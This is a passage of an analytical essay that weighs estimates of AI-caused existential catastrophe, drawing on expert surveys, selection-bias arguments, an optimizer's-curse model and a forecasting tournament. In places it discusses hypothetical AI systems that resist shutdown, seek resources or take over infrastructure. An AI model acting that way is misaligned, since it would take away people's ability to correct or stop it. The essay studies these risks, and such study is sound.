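|---|---|---|---|---|---|
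| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

The interquartile range covers only the middle half of the answers, so even researchers near the centre of the group disagreed a great deal. The means are two or three times the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more.

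Almost all respondents also answered a broader question, in which they assumed that machines will one day outdo people at every task and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was also 5% in 2016 and 2022.

About 68% of these respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of those who answered a question about other people's concern over future AI risks, 55% thought it came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

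These results all date from October 2023. Results from the 2024 wave were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from early 2026, still treated the 2023 wave as the latest large expert survey. A smaller repeated panel called LEAP began in 2025.

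A team at University College London published a larger survey in 2025, with over 4,000 respondents, but the question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). That headline overstates the result, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The answers suggest that extinction is not the main worry for most researchers, though only 4% of the people invited replied.

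### Who chose to answer

Response rates matter because worried researchers may be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI. An estimate can depend heavily on who takes part. Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013 about the effects of human-level AI (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Of the attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, 65% replied, and on average they gave existential catastrophe a 24% chance. Of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, 29% replied, and their average was 8%.

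*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, a survey of people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their average estimate on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in that survey. The Harvard version asked about "unimpeded" AI development, which may account for some of the difference.

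Grace has good answers to the simplest form of this worry. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Most tellingly, respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot be producing that figure.

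This check removes the enthusiasts, but it cannot include people who refused to take part because they thought the subject was silly. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, read the questions and declined because of their emphasis on existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents didn't take part for reasons related to their opinions.

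On the broader question, 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. Suppose that 10% of non-respondents were refusers who would all have done the same, and that everyone else would have answered as the respondents did. About 47% of the whole group would then be below 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%. It would fall below 5% if refusers made up about one in six non-respondents. The median is therefore reasonably safe from this kind of non-response, though not by a wide margin.

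Other differences in response rates partly cancel out. Women were about a third less likely to respond than average, and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of risk.

Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by a different team, which invited 2,652 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences and received 524 responses. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%. That is still far from zero, but it makes 5% look less like a fixed feature of expert opinion.

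### Changing the question

The AI Impacts team deliberately varied the wording of its questions, and some of the results cast doubt on the exact numbers. One question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Another asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116.

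Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be about the same, but they are 69 years apart. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. Respondents may have thought harder about obstacles to automating all occupations because that question came after several about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated.

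Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. When respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, the result was 17 years away, compared with 34 years when they gave probabilities for fixed dates.

This affects the first half of Ord's calculation, the 50% figure, which looked cautious compared with the 2016 survey's date of 2061. The same survey put the automation of all occupations at 2136, after the end of the century Ord considers. If he had used that question, 50% would have looked slightly high.

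The answers about extinction are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, researchers asked about loss of control gave a higher median and mean probability than those asked about AI advances in general. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to picture.

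The broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes produced a mean of only 9%, even though it covered more kinds of disaster and assumed that human-level AI would arrive. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the share they gave to the worst one. The average risk differs by a factor of two between these versions for no good reason.

### From 5% to one in 15 million

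A survey of the public found a difference much larger than a factor of two. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the XPT. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the tournament's results with the institute, says the participants were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States.

The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage. In another version of the question, it first gave them examples of unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

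This version changed both the answer format and the examples, so the result does not show which caused the drop. Readers debated the cause in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One thought that percentages make people think of ordinary uncertainties such as elections, while odds make them think of lotteries. Another suspected the examples and suggested a test pairing percentages with rare events and odds with common ones.

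Neither number seems to reflect a settled belief. One in 15 million would make AI much less dangerous than asteroids and comets, whose risk Ord puts at one in a million, and the graduates seem very unlikely to have compared the two. They probably had no particular number in mind until the question suggested a scale.

AI researchers might be less suggestible. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought that experts mostly had views already and that superforecasters were more used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect could be several orders of magnitude smaller and still change the conclusion. Grace argues that a researcher whose real guess was one in a million would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Researchers who had thought more about the subject, and had presumably seen other examples of small probabilities, also gave somewhat higher numbers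 than the rest.

These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers' median would fall by six orders of magnitude. A tenfold fall, from 5% to 0.5%, seems more plausible and would bring it to roughly the superforecasters' estimate. Grace knew of no other study that had found the effect, so its size among researchers is unknown. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

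### Why the worried know more of the vocabulary

The reasons behind such unstable estimates may be more informative than the estimates themselves. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, or about 10%. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Field also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship Field belonged to.

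The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution.

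The clusters are tendencies, and many respondents did not fit neatly into either. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea behind Ord's warning that capable systems would seek resources and resist shutdown. About 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried.

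Field thinks many sceptics have not encountered the arguments for AI risk, and this is probably partly right. About 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Someone who agrees without knowing why a capable system might prevent this has not really considered the objection.

But the causation could also run the other way. Someone already worried about AI has more reason to learn the vocabulary, and someone who joins a community that uses it may pick up the worry as well. Similarly, people who can explain the twelve houses of the zodiac are more likely than others to believe in astrology, but not because sceptics know too little about it. Familiarity with terms such as "coherent extrapolated volition", which 77% of respondents barely knew or had never heard of, may reflect contact with that community more than understanding of AI.

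The sample makes the correlation between familiarity and worry harder to interpret. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship. They rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 among academics. In a group of 111, ten people who are both very familiar with the ideas and very worried could account for a good part of the correlation. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance too.

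Exposure to the arguments seems able to raise estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median was between 40% and 60% before the Harvard event, which included a discussion with both sides represented. Afterward, the median among the 89 people who completed both surveys was 70%. The increase could mean that the arguments were sound or only that the speakers were persuasive. Neither explanation accounts for all of researchers' concern, though, since the AI Impacts respondents who had barely thought about the subject still gave a median of 5%.

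### Does a median of 5% corroborate Ord?

Surveys are good at showing how widespread a worry is. Grace notes that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was concerned about extinction, and the surveys show otherwise. A majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. Even after allowing generously for non-response and question wording, a substantial minority of the field takes the possibility seriously. It is less clear how much of that concern is about extinction itself, since the questions also covered permanent disempowerment. Press reports of a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity didn't mention disempowerment.

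The question with a 100-year deadline is the best one to compare with Ord's estimate. Like his estimate, it is not conditional on AGI and counts some disasters that people survive. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Ord's 10% falls between them, and both are within the factor of three he allowed for error, so on the face of it, hundreds of researchers roughly agree with him.

That agreement would be strong evidence only if researchers would have answered differently had the risk been much lower, and it is not obvious that they would have. Suppose a survey like this has a 60% chance of producing a median of around 5% if a well-informed person would put the risk at 10%, and a 50% chance if that person would put it at 1%. Someone who initially thought those two possibilities equally likely should raise their probability for the higher one from 50% to about 55%.

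The surveys would justify a bigger update if researchers knew something relevant that Ord did not. They know more about how AI systems work, but the largest disagreements in the step-by-step estimates were about whether people could stop AI systems that had begun to misbehave, and training neural networks teaches little about that. The median for extremely bad outcomes is also suspiciously stable. It was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys. Researchers may think the timing makes no difference to the danger, or they may answer 5% when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

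Ord's figure is also not independent of these surveys. He had already taken the 2016 results into account, so a later survey that repeats the question and gets the same answer adds little. Anyone who dismissed the risk because they thought AI experts all dismissed it should now raise their estimate considerably, but the surveys give very little help to someone who was already unsure whether the risk was 1% or 10%.

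## Who makes the estimates, and whether the pool is biased

The AI Impacts surveys reached thousands of people with no special interest in longtermism, but the estimates with the most reasoning behind them come from a much smaller group. Ord, Carlsmith and Soares all worked for organisations that study existential risk or fund work on it, and Soares arrived at his 77% while reviewing Carlsmith's report. Critics say that agreement within such a group means little, because its members were already worried when they joined and have since read one another's work.

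The criticism combines three claims: that people who already think the risk is high are more likely to enter the field, that they then learn from and defer to one another, and that the highest estimates get the most attention. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Who joins the field

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might go terribly wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect something similar of forecasters, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and worry about AI may draw people to forecasting.

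They give no figures for this, and their argument about AI researchers could also support the opposite conclusion. Anyone who thought AI had a one-in-five chance of ending human control would have a good reason not to build it, so the profession may attract optimists too. Most respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance below one in five.

The best data on who makes these estimates come from the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament. To find experts, the Forecasting Research Institute contacted existential-risk organisations, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. It chose 80 of the hundreds of people who expressed interest. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to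 existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%), so those who finished had selected themselves both by volunteering and by staying.

It is harder to say whether these ties explain the experts' higher estimates. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Suppose 42% of the AI experts had been to a meetup, as in the whole expert group, and all of them gave higher estimates than any expert who had not. The median non-attendee would then be at the 29th percentile of the AI experts, with an estimate a little above 0.25% and close to the superforecasters' median. So community ties could account for the entire gap, but only if almost all attendees gave higher estimates than almost all non-attendees.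 Otherwise, something else must explain part of the gap, and knowledge of AI is an obvious candidate. Some people will also have gone to a meetup because they were already worried.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at existential-risk centres in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). They point out that most of the field is in those two cities and the San Francisco Bay Area. They argue that judgments about risk that depend heavily on speculation will partly express the researchers' own preferences, biases and imagination.

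They also suggest how this could favour AI over other risks. Researchers looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone need a story about how it would happen. Climate scientists can use data to rule out many such stories, but nobody can yet rule out much about a machine that does not exist. A community worried about AI will also spend more time looking for ways it could go wrong than for reasons it would not, so even a fair-minded newcomer will find more arguments for worrying than against.

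Cremer and Kemp say that Ord's AI estimate relies on a survey of machine-learning researchers, but the survey supported only his 50% chance that advanced AI arrives. The 20% chance of catastrophe after that was his own judgment. If anything, this strengthens their complaint, because the second figure, which has no survey behind it, is more exposed to personal bias.

Much of their paper is about moral views. They think the field leans towards total utilitarianism and transhumanism, the view that there is value in moving beyond human biology, and that most people would reject both. These views can affect an estimate of existential catastrophe, because somebody has to decide which futures count as destroying humanity's potential. But the direction of the bias is unclear. A transhumanist might accept humanity giving way to happier artificial descendants, which many people would call a catastrophe.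 They might also see catastrophe in a comfortable world without further technological progress, though most people would not. Questions about extinction alone largely avoid this problem.

### What they read and whom they trust

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), is the fullest account of how the field forms its beliefs. They argue that several overlapping groups have become one "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

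Ahmed and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about humanity's future. The student chooses a career based on those debates, takes a job building language models, and keeps reading safety papers posted to the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues say that many real careers look like this. The student gets books, friends, career advice and professional reading from the same network. The study describes this network but doesn't measure how much people's estimates change as they move through it.

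*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the publication Transformer, reports that some researchers publish their findings mainly on LessWrong, a community forum. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, they must earn the trust of existing members, and the moderators do not consider professional work on alignment sufficient. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that non-academic safety researchers tended to give the same few reasons for avoiding ordinary machine-learning venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

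There are better reasons for not waiting on peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. The article adds that overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Still, outside reviewers are the most likely to notice an assumption that all insiders share. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up Ahmed and colleagues' worry about a monoculture that relies on trust and reputation, and proposes rules for documenting and sharing work so that outsiders can challenge it.

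Deference can also make the evidence circular. Ord chose his 20% partly because alignment researchers were finding their problem so difficult. If someone takes up alignment research after reading his book and later says in a survey how worried they are, their answer partly repeats Ord's opinion.

The community is not unanimous, though. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, reports more opposition than expected to the standard views, including the view that takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. Estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%. These people are clearly not all copying one number, but they could still share an error: if everyone's estimate were ten times too high, they would disagree just as much.

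### How much agreement is worth

Statisticians have a simple way to show what shared errors do. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The variance of their average is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the group:

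effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty estimates with a correlation of 0.6 count as 20/12.4, or about 1.6.

| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent estimates never exceeds 1/*r*, however large the group is. With a correlation of 0.6, a thousand insiders are worth less than two independent people. At the same correlation, if an outsider is as accurate as any single insider but makes unrelated errors, the outsider's estimate should get about 38% of the weight when it is averaged with those of all twenty insiders.

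The 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation for estimates of AI risk, and doing so directly would require knowing the true risk. The spread of opinions does not reveal the correlation either, because it reflects only the errors that people do not share. If people typically differ from the group's average by a factor of ten, a correlation of 0.6 means that the group as a whole is typically wrong by a factor of about 17. With the same spread, a shared error of about a factor of three gives a correlation of about 0.19, and twenty opinions then count as about 4.4 independent ones.

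When the effective number of opinions is low, someone who has understood Carlsmith's reasoning should not become much more confident on hearing that a dozen of his colleagues agree. The opinions could still be good. Twenty astronomers who calculate an asteroid's path from the same telescope data might count as little more than one astronomer, but their calculation could be excellent.

### Which estimates get heard

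There is less evidence that high estimates get more attention than low ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause, but they do not document this. Their best example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. That is higher than Ord's figure for AI, and would sound optimistic mainly to someone used to hearing higher ones. Cremer and Kemp add that the press widely reported Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk and repeatedly mistook it for the chance of extinction. A proper test would count how often journalists and politicians quote estimates of different sizes, and neither work includes one.

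If the claim is true, the effect could be large even when nobody is biased. Suppose twenty people estimate a risk, with about two thirds of them within a factor of three of the correct answer and errors equally likely in either direction. The highest estimate will typically be seven or eight times too high, so a newspaper that quoted only that one would report a 1% risk as 7% or 8%.

### The optimizer's curse

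The same thing can happen when one person compares many risks. In a June post on the EA Forum, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) applied a known statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, it is likely to be too high, because errors that raise an estimate also make it more likely to be picked. Sensible bidders at auctions allow for this by offering less than they think the item is worth, since the winner is usually someone who overvalued it.

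In titotal's example, threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B has 1%. An evaluator estimates them at 2% and 1.1%. The estimate for A is eight times the true figure, so A ranks above B even though B is four times as likely.

The full model works as follows:

1. Draw true probabilities for 100 threats from a power law, a distribution in which large values are rare. The smallest possible value is one in ten million, and threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare.
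2. Multiply each true probability by a random error. About 68% of the errors are within a factor of 100, and they are as likely to be too low as too high. Reduce any estimate over 100% to 100%.
3. Find the threat with the highest estimate, and divide that estimate by the threat's true probability.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the median.

The median overestimate is a factor of about 60,000. In a typical run, the top threat seems to have roughly a 1% chance of ending humanity when its true chance is closer to one in a million.

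The second step accounts for almost all of this factor. Among 100 draws from a bell curve, the largest is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. One standard deviation here is a factor of 100, so the largest error is a factor of about 100 to the power of 2.5, or 100,000. The true probabilities vary much less, with 90% within a factor of ten of the minimum. The model therefore nearly always selects the threat with the largest overestimate instead of the most dangerous one.

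titotal chose the size of the errors after looking at how widely experts disagree in surveys of existential risk. The power law comes from hazards such as earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, where small events greatly outnumber large ones. This is weaker support, as titotal admits, because those patterns compare large and small events of one kind, while the model compares different kinds of threat.

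| Version of the model | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Default: 100 threats, errors of about 100 times | 60,000 times |
| 10 threats | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | About 1 million times |
| Evaluators underrate every threat by 1,000 times on average | About 10 times |
| True dangers vary more, errors of about 30 times | Over 100 times |

Ord's table lists about ten threats, which would suggest a factor of 1,000. titotal argues for a larger number because people also considered and dismissed threats that aren't in the table.

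Another version has 50 well-understood threats, whose estimates are off by a factor of about 10, and 50 speculative ones, whose estimates are off by about 100. The highest-rated speculative threat appears 175 times as dangerous as the highest-rated well-understood one, but is actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord rates the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. On this model, someone who accepts both his numbers as first guesses but considers the AI one much less certain could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the bigger threat.

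One strong objection in the comments on the post came from dan.pandori, who thought the choice of parameters fully explained the result, since the true dangers span a factor of only about 100 while the errors span eight orders of magnitude. When titotal reran the model with more varied dangers and smaller errors, the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. That answers part of the objection, but the new figure is several hundred times smaller than the headline one.

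Another commenter, Jack_S, pointed out that the model excludes highly probable threats almost by assumption and that nobody in it learns from evidence. Under the default settings, only about one simulated world in 10,000 contains any threat with a true probability of 10% or more. Someone who starts from that assumption has to treat every 10% estimate as almost certainly wrong before hearing the argument for it.

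Jim Buhler raised a related problem in the comments. Someone comparing health charities can see from hundreds of past programmes that spectacular results are rare, and lower their estimate for any charity that seems spectacular on thin evidence. There is no such record for new technologies that might destroy humanity.

titotal says that the minimum probability in the model has no effect on the size of the curse. That is right for the average over many simulated worlds, but not for someone who already has an estimate of 10% and wants to know how far to lower it. With the minimum at one in ten million, the model implies a typical true risk of about one in two million behind that estimate. With the minimum at one in 10,000, it implies about one in 4,000. Neither minimum rests on data.

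Titotal is probably right about the direction of the error but has little basis for saying how large it is. Anyone who singled out AI because it looked worst on a list should lower their estimate somewhat, and by more if they think the estimate is very noisy. If Ord's errors are about a factor of three, as he said, the most inflated of ten estimates would typically be about five times too high, and the correction would lower his 10% to no less than 2%. Aird and titotal both think his errors are much larger. The size of the correction then depends on how much larger they are and on how dangerous new technologies usually are, and people disagree about both.

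### Selection among the unworried

Low estimates have a selection problem too. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed people worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the reaction to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Such academics were unlikely to read the arguments carefully, so their low estimates are not well informed. titotal notes that people with a low p(doom) may also leave safety organisations out of annoyance, which removes internal critics.

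People inside AI companies face pressure to play down the risks. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. People whose careers depend on a technology also have a motive to believe it is safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that people who want governments to restrict freedom have the burden of proof, so only upward biases matter. That may be a good rule for legislators, but it is a poor way to estimate a probability, because correcting errors in only one direction biases the estimate.

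How people came to hold a belief does not show that it is false. Many seismologists presumably chose their field because they already thought earthquakes were important, and they spend their careers among people who agree. That is a reason to give their agreement little weight, but not to doubt their measurements. AI safety has far fewer measurements, so correcting for selection matters more there. People should therefore rely less on what insiders believe and more on whether their arguments hold up.

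Members of the community can also have good judgment. Peter Wildeford, who helps lead two effective altruist organisations, came first out of 2,975 participants in a forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten and the forecasting site Metaculus, according to the blog's *Open Thread 419*. It would be odd to discount his forecasts about AI merely because of where he works, though one winner does not show that the movement as a whole forecasts well.

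Jack_S also objected to titotal that concern about AI has spread well beyond the original group. Hinton and his fellow neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio came to it from a different intellectual tradition, as did some Chinese academics. Jack_S says that the arguments persuaded them, and that the danger has since become more concrete as AGI has come closer.

Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are good evidence that a person does not have to be a longtermist to worry, but weaker evidence for any particular probability. People mention them because they are famous and worried, and a fair count would include equally eminent scientists who are not worried. The AI Impacts surveys are better in this respect, because the team invited researchers without regard to their opinions. Hinton and Bengio also spoke up after the arguments had been circulating for years, so their views may not be fully independent.

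### Telling bias from expertise

Both explanations predict that people who know the most about AI risk will be the most worried, as Field found in his survey. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what people believed before they entered the field. If newcomers arrive with high estimates that barely change, selection explains most of the pattern. If their estimates rise after they join, they may have learned something or absorbed the opinions of their new peers.

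Training programmes offer a way to study this. MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so it must reject many people who only just missed a place. It could ask all its applicants for an estimate when they apply and again a year later. Comparing those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would show how joining the community affects a person's views. Giving some of the rejected applicants the same reading to do alone would help separate the effect of the arguments from the influence of other people in the community.

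It would also help to pay people with no stake in the question to study both sides. The Harvard audience whose median estimate rose to 70% had chosen to attend, so its response is weak evidence. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report were closer to such a test, and they ended at about 1%. That counts against the idea that anyone who understands the case will become as worried as the people who make it. But superforecasters are a selected group too, chosen for doing well on questions that resolve within a few years.

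To test for the optimizer's curse, titotal suggests asking a research group to rank dangers whose true probabilities are known, then checking how much the group overestimates the top one. A group that overestimated it tenfold would have a reason to lower its estimate for AI. The most direct check is whether people with high estimates of AI risk also make better predictions about AI, judged once the outcomes are known. If they do, that would not prove them right about catastrophe, but groupthink would not easily explain their accuracy.

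## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions but usually know little about AI, and few AI experts have such a record. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had superforecasters and experts forecast the same risks and rewarded them for persuading each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar's summary of the AI results accidentally swaps the two numbers. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

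The tournament had four stages. Participants worked on their own forecasts and discussed them in teams. Superforecasters and experts exchanged views only after the first team stage. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments, and the institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

For questions about 2030 or earlier, the institute can eventually compare the forecasts with what happened. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and were scored on how closely they predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. The hope is that participants who expect others to seek the truth will seek it too, because it is the best guide to what the others will say. But the score depended on predicting other people, so participants had only an indirect reason to get their own long-range forecasts right.

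The table shows the median forecasts for AI catastrophe and extinction. In the tournament, catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
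| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so the relative disagreement between the groups was smaller for later dates.

The AI experts also disagreed a lot with each other, and a quarter of them thought extinction by 2100 was less likely than the typical superforecaster did. Using medians rather than averages matters a good deal when the numbers are this small. If one of the 88 superforecasters had put extinction by 2030 at 10%, the group's average would have been at least 0.11%, more than a thousand times its median.

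### The difficulty of killing everyone

The teams' most common argument against extinction was that it would be extremely hard to kill almost everybody. About two million people live in the Sahara, and one team put the number in tribes without outside contact at about ten thousand, twice the extinction threshold. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would have little reason to hunt these people down. One team compared this to exterminating the world's raccoons, which would be a lot of work and remove no threat. The armed forces of several nuclear powers would also probably attack any AI that tried to take over mines and chip factories.

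Other participants replied that living somewhere remote protects people only from an attacker that has to find them. An AI might cool the whole planet because computers run better in the cold, or remove oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. Either would kill people in the Sahara too. This reply is fair, but it assumes an AI that can remake the atmosphere without anyone stopping it, which would take much more capability than starting a war.

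The teams also disagreed about whether people would give AI dangerous powers. Some saw no benefit in faster decisions about nuclear weapons, and expected governments to keep humans in charge of them and to regulate AI. Others pointed out that militaries were already looking for ways to respond more quickly to a suspected nuclear attack, and might hand decisions to AI for that reason.

On timing, the sceptics noted that earlier predictions of imminent AGI had failed and that current methods might stop improving. Their opponents thought recent progress had been faster than forecasters predicted.

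### Comparing the forecasts with Ord's

Ord's 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. This ratio overstates the disagreement, because Ord's estimate covers the period to 2120 and includes catastrophes that people survive.

The deadline matters somewhat, because the superforecasters' figure rises by 0.35 percentage points between 2050 and 2100. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach about 0.52% by 2120, and Ord's estimate would be 19 times that figure.

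The difference in outcomes is harder to correct for. The number of people in the Sahara is a good reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone, but it has no bearing on whether humanity could permanently lose control of its future. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrived by 2070. On the same assumption, the XPT's superforecasters gave extinction by 2200 a 3% chance. The two groups were not the same people, but the comparison suggests that superforecasters consider the broader outcome perhaps twice as likely as extinction. Doubling 0.52% gives about 1%, so Ord's estimate is more like ten times theirs.

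AI is also not the risk on which they differ most.

| Risk | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 10% | 26 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 3.3% | 330 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| Natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.01% | 2.3 |
| All risks | 1% | 16.7% | 17 |

The figure for engineered pandemics comes from a single survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. It deserves less weight than the others. Even so, Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree about nuclear war and about natural hazards, which have a long record, but they disagree widely about the two technologies that have no such record.

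Hadshar writes that the different estimates have similar ratios between risks, with AI roughly ten times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. That is wrong for Ord, whose estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is about five times their estimate for nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported when it announced the results that people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. So part of the disagreement is probably about how fragile civilisation is, and knowing a lot about neural networks doesn't help much with that question.

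### What happens after AGI arrives

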